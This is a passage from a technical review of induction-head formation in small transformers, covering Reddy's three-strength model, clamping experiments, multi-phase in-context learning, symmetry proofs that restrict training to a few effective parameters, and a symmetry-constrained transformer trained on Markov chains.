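Here $a$ is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to the item before it, and $y$ is the target's score for the correct label. The margin $z$ is the correct answer's lead over each other label in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over each label outside the context. The formula nests three logits (numbers that enter a softmax), since $p$ determines $a$, $a$ enters $y$, and $y$ enters both margins. Reddy called the model phenomenological because it keeps these elements and ignores others, such as sampling noise and the irrelevant item vectors.

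The gradients show why the nesting matters. Write $q_{\text{in}}$ for the total probability that the model gives to wrong labels in the context and $q_{\text{out}}$ for the probability it gives to labels outside it. Gradient flow on the loss yields

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{(e^y-1)\,q_{\text{in}} + e^y q_{\text{out}}}{e^y+2N}, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = r\,G\,a, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = r\,G\,m\,a(1-a)$$

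$$G = \frac{e^y\left[(2N+1)\,q_{\text{in}} + 2N q_{\text{out}}\right]}{(e^y+2N)^2}$$

Training from $r = m = p = 0$ then goes through the following steps:

1. Only the readout strength can move, because the equation for $m$ contains the factor $r$ and the equation for $p$ contains both $r$ and $m$. Its initial speed is $(M-N)/(M(2N+1))$, or 0.044 for $M = 32$ and $N = 8$. It is slow because the correct label receives only one seventeenth of the attention. A larger $r$ lowers the loss by favouring labels that are in the context over those that are not.
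2. Once $r$ is positive, attending to the correct label lowers the loss, so the matching strength starts to grow. It grows slowly, because the first layer still attends almost evenly and $a$ is only 1/9.
3. Once $m$ is positive, sharper previous-token attention raises the score $y$, so the previous-token strength grows too. This raises $a$ and speeds up $m$. Both raise $e^y$, which speeds up all three.

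Solving the equations numerically for $M = 32$ and $N = 8$ gives $r \approx 2.2$, $m \approx 0.3$ and $p \approx 0.05$ after 50 units of time. The loss falls only from 3.47 to about 3.2 in the first 90 units, then drops below 1 in about ten more. Learning proceeds from the output back to the first layer, which extends the order found in the two-variable model by one step. Reddy's progress measures can't confirm the order of $m$ and $p$ in the full network, because attention to the correct label requires both.

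### When guessing from the context gains nothing

According to this account, the slow phase is what starts the induction head. Reddy tested this by removing it. If there are only as many labels as context pairs and each label appears exactly once, $M = N$, and choosing a label from the context is no better than choosing any label at all. The initial gradient on $r$ disappears, so the starting point becomes an exact saddle. Near it the loss is approximately

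$$\mathcal{L} \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{m\,r}{(N+1)(2N+1)}$$

This falls if $m$ and $r$ both become positive, which leads to the induction head, or if both become negative. In the second case, the target attends least to the correct label, and the classifier counts attention to a label as evidence against it. That can work when every label is in the context, but even with no attention on the correct label the margin $z$ is only $|r|/2N$, so the loss decreases slowly.

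With $M = N = 8$, two of six seeds of the reduced network formed an induction head, and the other four moved slowly towards a worse solution. Reddy then trained the full network on several combinations of $M$ and $N$, with six seeds each. The full network learned the task reliably when $M$ was larger than $N$ but not when they were equal. This is the best evidence for the three-number formula, because the formula correctly identified a kind of data on which the full network can fail. The formula can't be used to predict which seeds fail, since Reddy did not connect the network's initial weights to starting values of $r$, $m$ and $p$.

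The slow phase may matter less in language models, many of which use the same vectors to read and predict tokens. Reddy noted that this could align the classifier with the labels from the outset, in which case $r$ would start above zero and matching could begin immediately.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues criticised progress measures for showing only which quantities change together. In 2024, they instead held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training, a method they called clamping. They trained their image-labelling network with Adam and used five possible labels.

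They clamped activations because fixing weights gave unreliable results. Networks trained from different seeds store the copied token in different directions, so a fully trained first layer from one network doesn't work with the second layer of another. To supply the matching step, they set the attention of one second-layer head to 1 on the correct label. To supply the readout step, they used that head's attention scores for the two labels as the network's output scores.

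Reddy's three equations allow similar changes. In the following table, the network's times are how long the drop lasted, and the equations' times are the time until the loss had dropped, for $M = 32$ and $N = 8$.

| Supplied from the start | Network of Singh and colleagues | Reddy's three equations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps | About 100 units |
| Previous-token attention only | Almost unchanged | No equivalent |
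| Whole first-layer output | Drop over about 75,000 steps | About 30 units ($a = 1$) |
| Readout | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps | About 40 units ($r = 6$) |
| First-layer output and readout | Nearly exponential decline | About 5 units, almost no plateau |
| Matching attention | Smooth exponential decline | Smooth decline, no plateau |

The tasks and optimisers differ, so only the pattern is comparable, and it agrees well. Supplying one part shortens the plateau, and the plateau disappears when only one part remains to be learned. Supplying the matching attention is enough to remove the plateau because it replaces both the first layer and the comparison in the second.

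The row on previous-token attention shows that the equations leave out a step the network had to learn. A perfect attention pattern was of little use until the first layer had also learned to copy the token it attended to. Reddy's model includes that copying from the start, so its previous-token strength corresponds to the first layer's whole output.

The three equations also mispredict the effect of the number of labels, $M$. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, more labels made copying harder to learn and delayed the drop. In the equations, a larger $M$ increases the initial speed of $r$, so the drop should come slightly earlier. This is probably because $r$ represents the classifier's vectors for all labels at once. In a real network, the vector for one label gets a useful signal mainly when that label is the answer, which becomes rarer as labels are added. The equations also leave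 out the number of classes, although having more classes slowed the matching in the network.

### What the toy model adds

The three-factor toy model of Singh and colleagues contains even less of the transformer. It explains why a chain of three parts stalls longer than a chain of two. With scalar factors that all have a small value $\varepsilon$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon^2)^2 \approx \tfrac12 - \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{for two factors,}\qquad \tfrac12(1-\varepsilon^3)^2 \approx \tfrac12 - \varepsilon^3 \quad\text{for three.}$$

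At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the third factor makes the improvement a hundred times smaller. With three factors, the second derivatives at the saddle are all zero, so the usual test for a saddle is inconclusive. Singh and colleagues therefore had to prove directly that the loss falls in one direction and rises in another.

The toy model also illustrates Singh and colleagues' objection to progress measures, which is that a sudden rise in a measure doesn't mean the part it tracks is itself hard to learn. In an ordinary run, a measure of one factor's progress jumps together with the loss, although the same factor learns smoothly when the other two are already in place. In the transformer, copying likewise seemed to form suddenly when they inserted perfect matching attention into saved checkpoints of an ordinary run, but it formed gradually when they kept matching attention perfect throughout training.

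Neither reduced model covers the redundancy in Singh and colleagues' network. The strongest induction head alone reached 98% accuracy, but the other seven together did about as well without it. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads drew on more than one of them. The first layer also provided part of the information that the second layer copied, since removing the first layer's output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns intact lowered accuracy to 55%. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, which a model with a single previous-token strength would not predict.

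### Tasks that need more than one circuit

In Reddy's task the answer is always in the context, so one circuit is enough. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, instead gave the network three tasks, each with its own assignment of labels to items. The network sees four labelled examples from one task and has to label an item that is not among them, so it must work out which task applies and recall the label from its weights. The architecture was close to Reddy's, with two attention layers and one head in each.

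Accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention pattern changed at each one:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query itself | The query itself |
| 2 | About 75% | The labels in the context | The query itself |
| 3 | 100% | The item before each label | The labels in the context |

In the first phase the network ignores the context and guesses among the labels that the item has in the three tasks. In the second it uses the context labels, but not the items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues calculated how much this helps in a simpler version with two tasks, $K$ classes and no repeated labels. The item then has two possible labels. If one of them is already in the context, it belongs to another item and the other must be correct. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, so the expected accuracy is

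$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 79% for $K = 8$ and 56% for $K = 32$. Networks restricted to the second-phase circuit came very close to these values. In the three-task setting, networks with only the first- or second-phase circuit stopped at the accuracy of that phase, while networks with the final circuit went straight to 100%.

Reddy's two attention parameters can't describe this sequence. The first layer attends to labels in the second phase and to preceding items in the third, so its function changes rather than growing stronger. Previous-token attention remains useful in the final circuit, but matching doesn't, because the query item need not appear in the context. The second layer attends to the labels as a group, and Reddy had removed the parameter for this attention after finding it unnecessary. When Minegishi and colleagues used a single task and always included a matching item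 in the context, they recovered an induction head that forms in one jump. The two parameters are therefore adequate for that case but not for in-context learning in general.

The number of visible jumps also depends on the data and the architecture. With 128 or more classes, the network skipped the second phase, as the formula suggests, because context labels then rule out little. Higher burstiness tended to remove the first phase. With 16 or more examples in the context, the network learned in a single phase. When the network had two or more heads per layer, its accuracy rose smoothly, as some heads kept the first circuit while others developed the final one. The attention measures of individual heads still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve is not evidence that the underlying circuits formed smoothly.

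Abrupt matching may not be necessary either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compared ordinary training with a modified procedure called HAPAX. Strong matching appeared suddenly in 12 of 128 heads under ordinary training, but in only one head under HAPAX, where it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. The HAPAX model still acquired in-context abilities beyond copying.

### The parts that later models kept

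Later work has reused the three strengths more than the original equations. Muşat and colleagues, who did not write the circuit in by hand, proved that the training of a modified transformer stays within 19 dimensions, and found empirically that only three of these account for the induction head. Gibson and colleagues, from Reddy's group, still track previous-token attention and matching attention to identify what a network is doing. In their experiments, previous-token attention also became strong in networks that used pairs of neighbouring tokens to recognise a memorised process, so only matching attention was specific to the induction head.

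## A proof that training stays in 19 dimensions, of which 3 suffice

Muşat and colleagues derived their 19 effective parameters by working out which changes gradient descent can make to a network's weights. The number does not depend on the network's size, and the three parameters that form the induction head correspond to Reddy's.

### The trained weights behind the idea

Muşat and colleagues started from a fairly ordinary attention-only transformer with two layers, one head per layer and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Its input was eight item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one of the items, and it had to output that item's label. They trained it for 300 steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

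Single entries of a trained weight matrix are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted the matrices into scores between tokens and positions. Each converted matrix was dominated by one line of large entries. In the first layer, these were each position's score for the position before it. In the second, they were each token's score for positions where the first layer had retrieved the same token. The output matrix predicted whatever token the second layer had retrieved. Some noise remained, but the large entries in each line were similar enough to summarise with one number.

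### A transformer that keeps its information apart

For the proof, Muşat and colleagues used a simpler task and a modified network. Each sequence contains $N$ pairs of an item vector $a_i$ and a label vector $b_i$, each with $D$ random entries. The network also gets a position vector $u_i$ with each item and $\Pi u_i$ with its label, where the matrix $\Pi$ swaps the two halves of a vector. This fixed relation lets the network learn which label follows which item. The query is one of the items without its position vector, and the loss is the squared error of the predicted label. All vectors are new in every sequence, so the network can't memorise any pair.

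The network differs from a standard transformer in three ways. Each layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding it, so the vector grows from $2D$ to $4D$ and then $8D$ entries. In each head, a single matrix replaces the query and key matrices. The heads have no value matrices, so they copy what they attend to without altering it.

| Matrix | Size | Weights | Effective parameters |
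|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | $2D \times 2D$ | $4D^2$ | 3 |
| Second-layer attention | $4D \times 4D$ | $16D^2$ | 12 |
| Output | $8D \times D$ | $8D^2$ | 4 |
| Total | | $28D^2$ | 19 |

With $D = 64$, the network has 114,688 weights. Doubling $D$ quadruples this number but leaves the 19 effective parameters unchanged.

Appending is equivalent to having a residual stream so wide that different pieces of information never overlap. Leaving out the value matrices is a bigger simplification, because the modified network copies perfectly from the start, whereas Singh and colleagues' network had to learn to copy.

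### Why each block has so little freedom

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that training uses the population loss, and that the data is isotropic, meaning that rotating all items and labels together leaves their distribution unchanged. The same must hold when the position vectors are rotated. Random Gaussian vectors meet this condition.

The block of the output matrix that reads the second layer's result shows how the argument works. Let $v$ be the vector that the second layer retrieves for the query, $\hat y$ the prediction and $y$ the correct label, all written as rows. For one example, the gradient of this block is

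$$G = 2\,v^\top(\hat y - y)$$

Now multiply every item and label by an orthogonal matrix $E$. The attention scores depend on inner products, which a rotation preserves, so both heads attend to the same positions as before. The second layer therefore retrieves $vE$, the prediction becomes $\hat yE$ and the correct label becomes $yE$. The gradient changes to

$$2\,(vE)^\top(\hat yE - yE) = E^\top G E$$

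For a single example, this is usually a different matrix. But the rotated examples have the same distribution as the originals, so the average gradient $\bar G$ must satisfy $\bar G = E^\top \bar G E$ for every $E$.

Two choices of $E$ are enough to determine the form of $\bar G$. If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, every off-diagonal entry in that row and column changes sign, so these entries must be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, it also swaps two diagonal entries, so these must be equal. Therefore $\bar G = gI$.

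Blocks that connect a position vector with an item or label can't change. Flipping the sign of all position vectors doesn't change the data distribution but reverses the sign of these blocks' gradient, which must therefore be zero. Blocks that connect positions with positions have the form $gI + h\Pi$, with two free numbers $g$ and $h$, because the rotation has to preserve the relation between an item's position and its label's.

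The argument works only if the weights already have this form, since otherwise a rotation could change the attention scores. Zero weights have this form and each update preserves it, so weights that start at zero keep it throughout training. The proof covers gradient descent with steps of any size.

### Why three of the 19 are enough

Muşat and colleagues then trained the modified network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches and so violates the second assumption. The final weights still had the predicted structure. In a run with $D = 32$, $N = 16$ and batches of 256, the loss dropped as three effective parameters grew much larger than the others: the previous-token strength (the $\Pi$ part of the first layer), the matching strength and the readout strength.

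Training these three alone was enough to pass the restriction test. This result is empirical, since the symmetry argument gives no reason to choose them over the other 16. When all 19 are free, training moves outside these three from the start. Both layers initially spread their attention evenly and return the same average of the context, so the output weight that reads the first layer's average gets the same initial gradient as the readout strength. Holding that weight at zero keeps it from competing with the readout strength, which may be why the restricted network learned slightly faster.

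The test supports the claim that three effective parameters are enough for the modified network. The ordinary transformer from the first experiment had weights of a similar form, but Muşat and colleagues did not restrict its training in this way.

### The order in which the strengths emerge

With only three parameters, the loss has an exact formula. Write $p$, $m$ and $r$ for the previous-token, matching and readout strengths. Under conditions described below, the loss is

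$$\mathcal L = 1 - \frac{2rs}{s+2N-1} + \frac{r^2(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2}$$

$$s = e^{ma}, \qquad a = \frac{e^p}{e^p+2N-2}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to the item before it, and $s$ is the weight of the correct label in the second layer's softmax, where every other token has weight 1. The product $ma$ also appears in Reddy's formula, but here $r$ multiplies the retrieved vector directly, without a third softmax.

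Muşat and colleagues say that a parameter has emerged when it passes ½. They prove that for large $N$ the readout strength emerges first, at time $\Theta(N)$. The matching strength emerges next and the previous-token strength last, both at times $\Theta(N^2)$, meaning that each time stays between two constant multiples of $N^2$.

Gradient flow on the formula shows where these powers come from:

1. Even an untrained second layer returns the average of the context, which contains a small part of the correct label. Using this average lowers the loss a little, so the readout strength grows at a rate of about $(1-r)/N$ and passes ½ after about $0.69N$ units of time.
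2. The matching strength then grows at a rate of about $e^p/2N^2$. One factor of $1/N$ comes from the second layer, which gives the correct label only about $1/2N$ of its attention. The other comes from the first layer, where that label holds only a faint copy of the item before it.
3. The previous-token strength follows the equation $dp/dt = m(1-a)\,dm/dt$, so it can't move until $m$ is positive. While $a$ is small, this gives $p \approx m^2/2$. When $m$ reaches ½, $p$ is only about ⅛, and it reaches ½ when $m$ is about 1.

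Inserting $p \approx m^2/2$ into the rate for $m$ gives emergence times of about $0.96N^2$ for matching and $1.71N^2$ for previous-token attention. The loss drops after about

$$2N^2\int_0^\infty e^{-m^2/2}\,dm = \sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2 \approx 2.5N^2$$

This is the same integral as in the two-variable model of sparse attention, with $2N^2$ in place of $\sqrt d\,T$.

For $N = 16$, solving the equations numerically gives emergence times of about 11 for readout, 260 for matching and 450 for previous-token attention. Muşat and colleagues say in-context learning has emerged when all three have passed ½, which happens at 450. The loss is still 0.97 then, and it doesn't fall below ½ until about 630. The times 450 and 630 both grow as $N^2$, so the scaling law is the same under either criterion, but the choice affects any comparison with a measured loss curve.

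### What the quadratic law depends on

The formula and the emergence times require more than the 19-parameter proof does:

- Only the three strengths can change, and they follow gradient flow from zero.
- All items, labels and position vectors have length one and are orthogonal to one another. This needs at least $2N$ dimensions, so 16 pairs need at least 32.
- The query always refers to the last pair in the context.
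- No token can attend to itself, which ordinary transformers allow.

The third condition matters because a label's first-layer average includes all earlier items. If the target pair comes last, only its label's average includes the queried item. If the target pair comes earlier, the averages for all later labels include that item too, and the second layer has to distinguish between these labels. Even when the target is always last, the network still needs a full induction head because it can't locate the last pair from the random position vectors.

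Muşat and colleagues checked the law by training with $D = 256$ and batches of 64 for several values of $N$. The time until in-context learning followed a quadratic curve in $N$. However, they again let only the three strengths change, and they kept the inputs orthonormal and the target in the last position. The experiment therefore shows that the derivation is correct and that the law still holds with small batches, but it doesn't test whether the network obeys the law when all its weights can change.

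They also lowered the threshold for matching and previous-token attention to 0.1 to make the gap between them easier to see. According to the equations, previous-token attention takes about 1.8 times as long as matching to reach ½, but about 4.3 times as long to reach 0.1.

The closest outside evidence is still Zucchet and colleagues' exponent of 2.25 for associative recall, because Gibson and colleagues' $N/\log N$ law is for a different task.

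### From one task to a class of tasks

In July 2026, Musat and colleagues extended the symmetry argument to what they call block-list tasks. In these tasks, the context consists of short blocks of tokens, and the network has to complete the last block. Associative recall has this form, with blocks of two tokens, as do tasks in which the network must match several preceding tokens or follow a chain of pairs.

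The new proof replaces rotations with two changes that real text might allow. The first relabels the tokens but keeps associated pairs together. If "salt" goes with "pepper" and "bread" with "butter", the two pairs can swap roles. The second shifts the positions of the blocks, as if irrelevant text separated them. Because neither change affects the data distribution, only a few elementary operations can appear in the average gradient. A head can attend to the same token, its associated partner, the same position, or a position a few places earlier in the block. Each operation can act on the original vectors or anything earlier heads have retrieved.

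For two layers with one head each and blocks of two tokens, this gives 28 effective parameters, with four in the first layer, 16 in the second and eight in the output. The nine additional parameters all come from the associated partner, which adds one to the first layer, four to the second and four to the output. They let the network store fixed associations in its weights, which was impossible with the random vectors of the earlier task. The proof also now holds when training starts anywhere in the subspace, not only at zero weights.

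The proof still requires all associations to be interchangeable, although words in real text differ in frequency and meaning. It also assumes that token and position vectors are orthonormal and that rare tokens get new vectors in every sequence. The value and output matrices of each head are fixed and write to separate parts of the residual stream. Musat and colleagues call this their main simplification and only sketch how to remove it. They also argue that the result still holds with MLPs and layer normalisation if the weights of these components have a matching structure.

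The subspace also has more dimensions in larger networks. The same construction gives 100 effective parameters for three layers with one head each, and 2,786 for two layers with eight heads each, as in Singh and colleagues' network. The residual stream must also be exponentially wider as depth increases, because every combination of earlier heads needs its own space.

### Memory as a fourth parameter

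To test the 28-parameter model, Musat and colleagues trained a network with about 50,000 weights on sequences of four pairs and a query. They used plain stochastic gradient descent for 250 steps, one random seed, and the same fixed value matrices as in the proof. Only four of the 28 parameters grew appreciably. Three were the strengths of the induction head, and the fourth was a memory that predicts a token's usual partner without using the context.

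They then deleted parts of the trained network and measured the accuracy that remained. In the table, in-context accuracy is the accuracy on rare tokens, whose partners appear only in the context. Memory accuracy is the accuracy on common tokens whose partners are missing from the context.

| Parts kept | Training loss | In-context accuracy | Memory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
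| Four parameters | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Three strengths of the induction head | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Memory only | 4.34 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Removing any one of the three strengths from the induction head reduced in-context accuracy to 0.05 or less. When Musat and colleagues trained only the four parameters, both abilities developed much as they had in the unrestricted network.

The fourth parameter makes it possible to calculate how memory slows the induction head. Let $f$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, and $v$ the share of common queries whose answer in the context differs from the usual one. Once the memory has formed, the gradient on the induction head shrinks by the factor

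$$f + (1-f)v$$

With $f = v = 0.1$, the induction head receives only 19% of its former gradient, because the memory already answers the other queries correctly. Repetition within the context increases the gradient, by a factor of about $b$ if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among many other pairs. These two results offer an explanation for some of the data effects that Reddy observed. But Musat and colleagues' run is a poor test of the first result, since 90% of its tokens were rare and the predicted reduction in gradient was at most 10%.

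Deeper networks also use more directions than they need. Musat and colleagues trained single-head transformers to follow a chain of two pairs, projected the trained weights onto the subspace and removed every direction that did not affect performance. The remaining circuits included a few directions that were not necessary but slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

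### Invariant sets that need no symmetry in the data

Both proofs stop working if the data lacks the required symmetry. Some restrictions on training come from the architecture alone and hold for any dataset and loss. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, studied these with methods from geometric control theory. Their simplest example is a network with two neurons:

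$$F(x) = a_1e^{w_1x} + a_2e^{w_2x}$$

If $a_1 = a_2$ and $w_1 = w_2$, the two neurons have the same gradient on every example, so they stay identical. The network then has two effective parameters instead of four and behaves like a single neuron with twice the output. Zhao and colleagues proved that this is the only nontrivial restriction of its kind in the example, apart from its mirror image: neurons that start different never become exactly equal, though they may come arbitrarily close.

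More generally, Zhao and colleagues showed that symmetries of a network, such as being able to swap two neurons without changing the output, create these invariant sets, and that typical two-layer networks have no others. Their results are for fully connected networks, and they mention transformers only as a possible extension. The basic argument also applies to two heads in the same transformer layer, which stay identical if they start with identical weights.

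Such sets are more general than the 19-dimensional subspace but less informative. They show that a wide network can behave like a narrower one, but they don't identify previous-token attention or matching. The proof has to use the structure of the task to do that.

### Staying, being drawn in and moving in few directions

Papers on low-dimensional training make three claims that are easy to confuse, though none implies the others: training that starts in a subspace stays there, training that starts near the subspace moves towards it, and the path of an observed run has few principal directions.

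The loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ from the introduction illustrates the difference between staying and being drawn in. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = -(1-ab)(a-b), \qquad \frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = (1-ab)(a+b)$$

Training that starts on the line $a = b$ or the line $a = -b$ stays on it, so both lines are invariant. But as long as $ab < 1$, the gap between $a$ and $b$ shrinks, so training moves towards the first line and away from the second. A run that starts at $(0.1, -0.1)$ ends at $(0, 0)$ with a loss of ½, while one that starts at $(0.1, -0.09)$ leaves the line and eventually solves the task. A researcher could not tell from a proof of invariance alone which line describes real runs.

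For the induction head, the evidence that training moves toward the subspace comes only from experiments. Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer from random weights, and its weights ended close to the predicted form. In the 2026 network, the weights became more aligned with the subspace during training.

But alignment can improve without the weights moving closer to the subspace, if the part inside it grows and the part outside stays the same. The deletion experiment suggests that some of the outside part remained. Keeping only the four parameters lowered the loss from 1.41 to 1.06, so the deleted weights were still large enough to raise the loss.

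Researchers often use principal component analysis to test whether the path of a training run stays within a few directions. The method finds the directions that account for most of the variation between saved copies of the weights. A high percentage of variation along a few directions can be misleading, because a long random walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps has about 61% of its variation along one direction and 94% along ten, even though it has no preferred direction and isn't confined to any subspace.

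Muşat and colleagues in 2025 and Musat and colleagues in 2026 derived the directions from the task before looking at the path, so their measurements are more informative. Their finding that three of 19 or four of 28 parameters grow is a real result about the circuit, though it doesn't measure how much the weights move outside the subspace. The restriction tests show that these simplified networks can learn without such movement, but neither paper reports the same test on a transformer that also has to learn its value matrices.

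## A symmetry-constrained transformer trained on Markov chains

In the recall tasks of Reddy and of Muşat and colleagues, the one correct answer appears somewhere in the context. A network that predicts a random process must instead combine evidence from many places. Gibson and colleagues studied this case with Markov chains, and their reduced model gives a different law for the plateau's length.

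A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The entry $T_{\tau\mu}$ of its transition matrix $T$ is the probability of moving from state $\mu$ to state $\tau$. The chains have ten states, and the ten probabilities out of each state are drawn uniformly from all sets that add up to one. The theory covers the case where every training sequence comes from a new chain, so memorising old chains doesn't help.

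The network can predict the next state by counting how often each state has occurred, or by counting how often each state has followed the current one. Suppose a chain with two states has produced A B A B A B A. State frequencies slightly favour another A, which makes up four of the seven states. Transition frequencies favour B, which followed A all three times. The best estimate from transitions is

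$$\frac{n_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_\mu+C}$$

where $n_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of moves from $\mu$ to $\tau$ so far, $n_\mu$ is the number of moves out of $\mu$, and $C$ is the number of states. In the example, this gives B a probability of 4/5. With ten states, guessing evenly costs $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, and a network that knew the transition matrix would have a loss of about 1.93.

Transformers learn the two methods in this order. The loss levels off a little below 2.30 while the network uses state frequencies, then drops abruptly when it switches to transition frequencies. The network implements the second method with a statistical version of the induction head, which attends to every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states there. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* gives the output of an ideal head as the ratio $n_{\tau\mu}/n_\mu$,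 without the smoothing terms. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) adds that a head with softer matching also gives some weight to partial matches, which smooths the estimate.

### An earlier model of the same task

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states. The networks first assigned all states equal probability, then used state frequencies, and finally used transition frequencies. A one-layer network never learned to use transition frequencies.

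To explain the sequence, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a vector $v$ and a small matrix $W$, with no softmax. $v$ has one weight for each distance the first layer can look back, and $W$ sets which states the second layer matches. The model counts transitions when $v$ selects the previous position and $W$ is the identity, and it counts states when $v$ selects the current position and all entries of $W$ are equal.

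Edelman and colleagues then calculated the first two steps of gradient descent from a uniform start for chains with two states. The first step moves $W$ in the right direction, because its diagonal entries grow about four times as much as the others. But it does not improve $v$, because it mostly strengthens attention to the current position. The weight for the previous position becomes the largest only in the second step. The second layer therefore has to improve before the first one can, as in the models of the induction head described earlier. They also proved that two steps can reach the solution, but only if the second step uses specially chosen chains.

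The model unexpectedly predicted that training would also strengthen attention to positions three, five and seven steps back, although these positions are ultimately of no use. Full transformers with relative position embeddings showed the same pattern shortly before their loss dropped.

However, the model does not match the transformers' learning curve at the plateau. The transformers spent a long time using state frequencies, while the model spent little or no time on that solution, even though it can represent it. Edelman and colleagues suspected that the simpler solution delays learning of the better one. When they trained transformers on chains whose state frequencies contain no information, the networks learned much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

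### From 91,000 weights to eight and the positional biases

The full network of Gibson and colleagues has two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. That makes about 91,000 weights. It uses rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, and trains with AdamW. The reduction takes six steps:

1. Each state becomes a fixed vector with a single 1 among ten entries, which removes the learned embeddings.
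2. Each attention layer writes its output to a separate part of the residual stream, as in the network of Muşat and colleagues. This leaves the value matrices and the first MLP with nothing to do, so they drop out.
3. A relative positional bias replaces the rotary encoding. It is one adjustable number per distance, which the head adds to its score.
4. One matrix per head replaces the separate query and key matrices.
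5. A weighted average of four simple predictions replaces the last MLP.
6. The ten states are interchangeable, so relabelling them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Each $10\times10$ block of a score matrix therefore needs only one value on its diagonal and another off it. The second value raises all scores equally, which softmax ignores, so one number per block remains.

The last step uses relabelling where Muşat and colleagues used rotations. Gibson and colleagues call the result a symmetry-constrained attention-only transformer, or SA-transformer.

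To write it down, let $s_i$ be the state at position $i$ and $u_i(\sigma)$ the share of its attention that the first layer at position $i$ gives to state $\sigma$. If the first layer attends evenly, $u_i$ contains the frequencies of the states up to that point. The attention scores in the two layers are

$$\text{score}^{(1)}_{ij} = b_0\,[s_i=s_j] + P^{(1)}_{i-j}$$

$$\text{score}^{(2)}_{ij} = b_1[s_i=s_j] + b_2\,u_i(s_j) + b_3\,u_j(s_i) + b_4\sum_\sigma u_i(\sigma)u_j(\sigma) + P^{(2)}_{i-j}$$

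where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $P$ stands for the positional biases. After softmax, the second layer's scores become shares $a_{ij}$. With $x_i$ for the vector of the state at position $i$, the prediction after $N$ states is

$$\hat y = w_A x_N + w_B u_N + w_C\sum_{i\le N} a_{Ni}\,x_i + w_D\sum_{i\le N} a_{Ni}\,u_i$$

The four terms repeat the current state, use the first layer's average, use the states the second layer retrieves, and average the first layer's averages. Their weights are positive and add up to one, so three are free. With the five $b$ parameters, that makes eight, but there are 2,048 positional biases for sequences of 1,024 states.

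Step 2 differs from the trained network. Gibson and colleagues traced that network's circuits by replacing the vector carried by one connection at a time with an average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The second layer's queries, its keys and the information it retrieved all came mainly through the first MLP, which the SA-transformer lacks. They consider the two routes functionally equivalent. This is plausible for the finished circuit, but having to train the MLP could also affect how long the circuit takes to form.

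### The parameters that move

Gibson and colleagues trained the SA-transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent to predict only the state that follows each sequence. To test the symmetry argument, they started all 500 entries of the two score matrices at zero and let them all change during training, without imposing the symmetry.

The loss showed the same plateau and sudden drop as in the full network. Only one block of the score matrices grew, and its diagonal entries grew about equally, as the argument predicts. This block belongs to $b_3$, which makes the second layer attend to positions where the first layer has stored the current state. It is the matching strength, $m$. Among the positional biases, the one for the previous position in the first layer dominated. This is the previous-token strength, $p$. The remaining attention parameters can be set to zero, which leaves

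$$\text{score}^{(1)}_{ij} = p\,[j=i-1], \qquad \text{score}^{(2)}_{Ni} = m\,u_i(s_N)$$

and the three free mixture weights. The readout strength corresponds to $w_C$. When $w_C = 1$ and both $p$ and $m$ are very large, the prediction is exactly the ratio $n_{\tau\mu}/n_\mu$.

All four mixture weights start at ¼. Repeating the current state is a bad prediction on average, so $w_A$ quickly falls to zero. While attention is even, the other three terms all return the state frequencies, so their weights settle at ⅓ each. The network is then on the plateau. Unlike in the models of Reddy and of Muşat and colleagues, the readout is already well above zero, so learning $m$ doesn't require the readout to grow first.

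### Why averages predict a saddle

The plateau is easier to analyse if we assume the context is so long that every running frequency has reached its long-run value. The first layer then stores the same vector at every position. Raising $m$ alone adds the same amount to all the second layer's scores, which changes nothing. Raising $p$ alone replaces an average with a single earlier state that has the same long-run probabilities. Neither change lowers the loss.

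The first term that lowers the loss is the product $mp$. It is positive when both parameters are positive, which leads to the induction head, but also when both are negative. In the second case, the first layer leaves the previous state out of its average, and the second layer attends more to positions where the current state is underrepresented. This also increases attention to positions that follow the current state, but only slightly, since omitting one state from a long average hardly changes it. The start of the plateau would then be an exact saddle point, and small random differences would determine whether both parameters become positive or negative. Reddy's equations had this problem when there were as many labels as context pairs.

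The SA-transformer reliably forms an induction head, so the simple analysis must be missing something. Gibson and colleagues calculated the averages more carefully and found two small terms that it drops:

$$\mathcal L \approx \mathcal L_0 - c_m m - c_p\,p - c_m\,mp, \qquad c_m = \frac{w_C\,I\,H_N}{N}, \qquad c_p = \frac{w_B F_1}{N}$$

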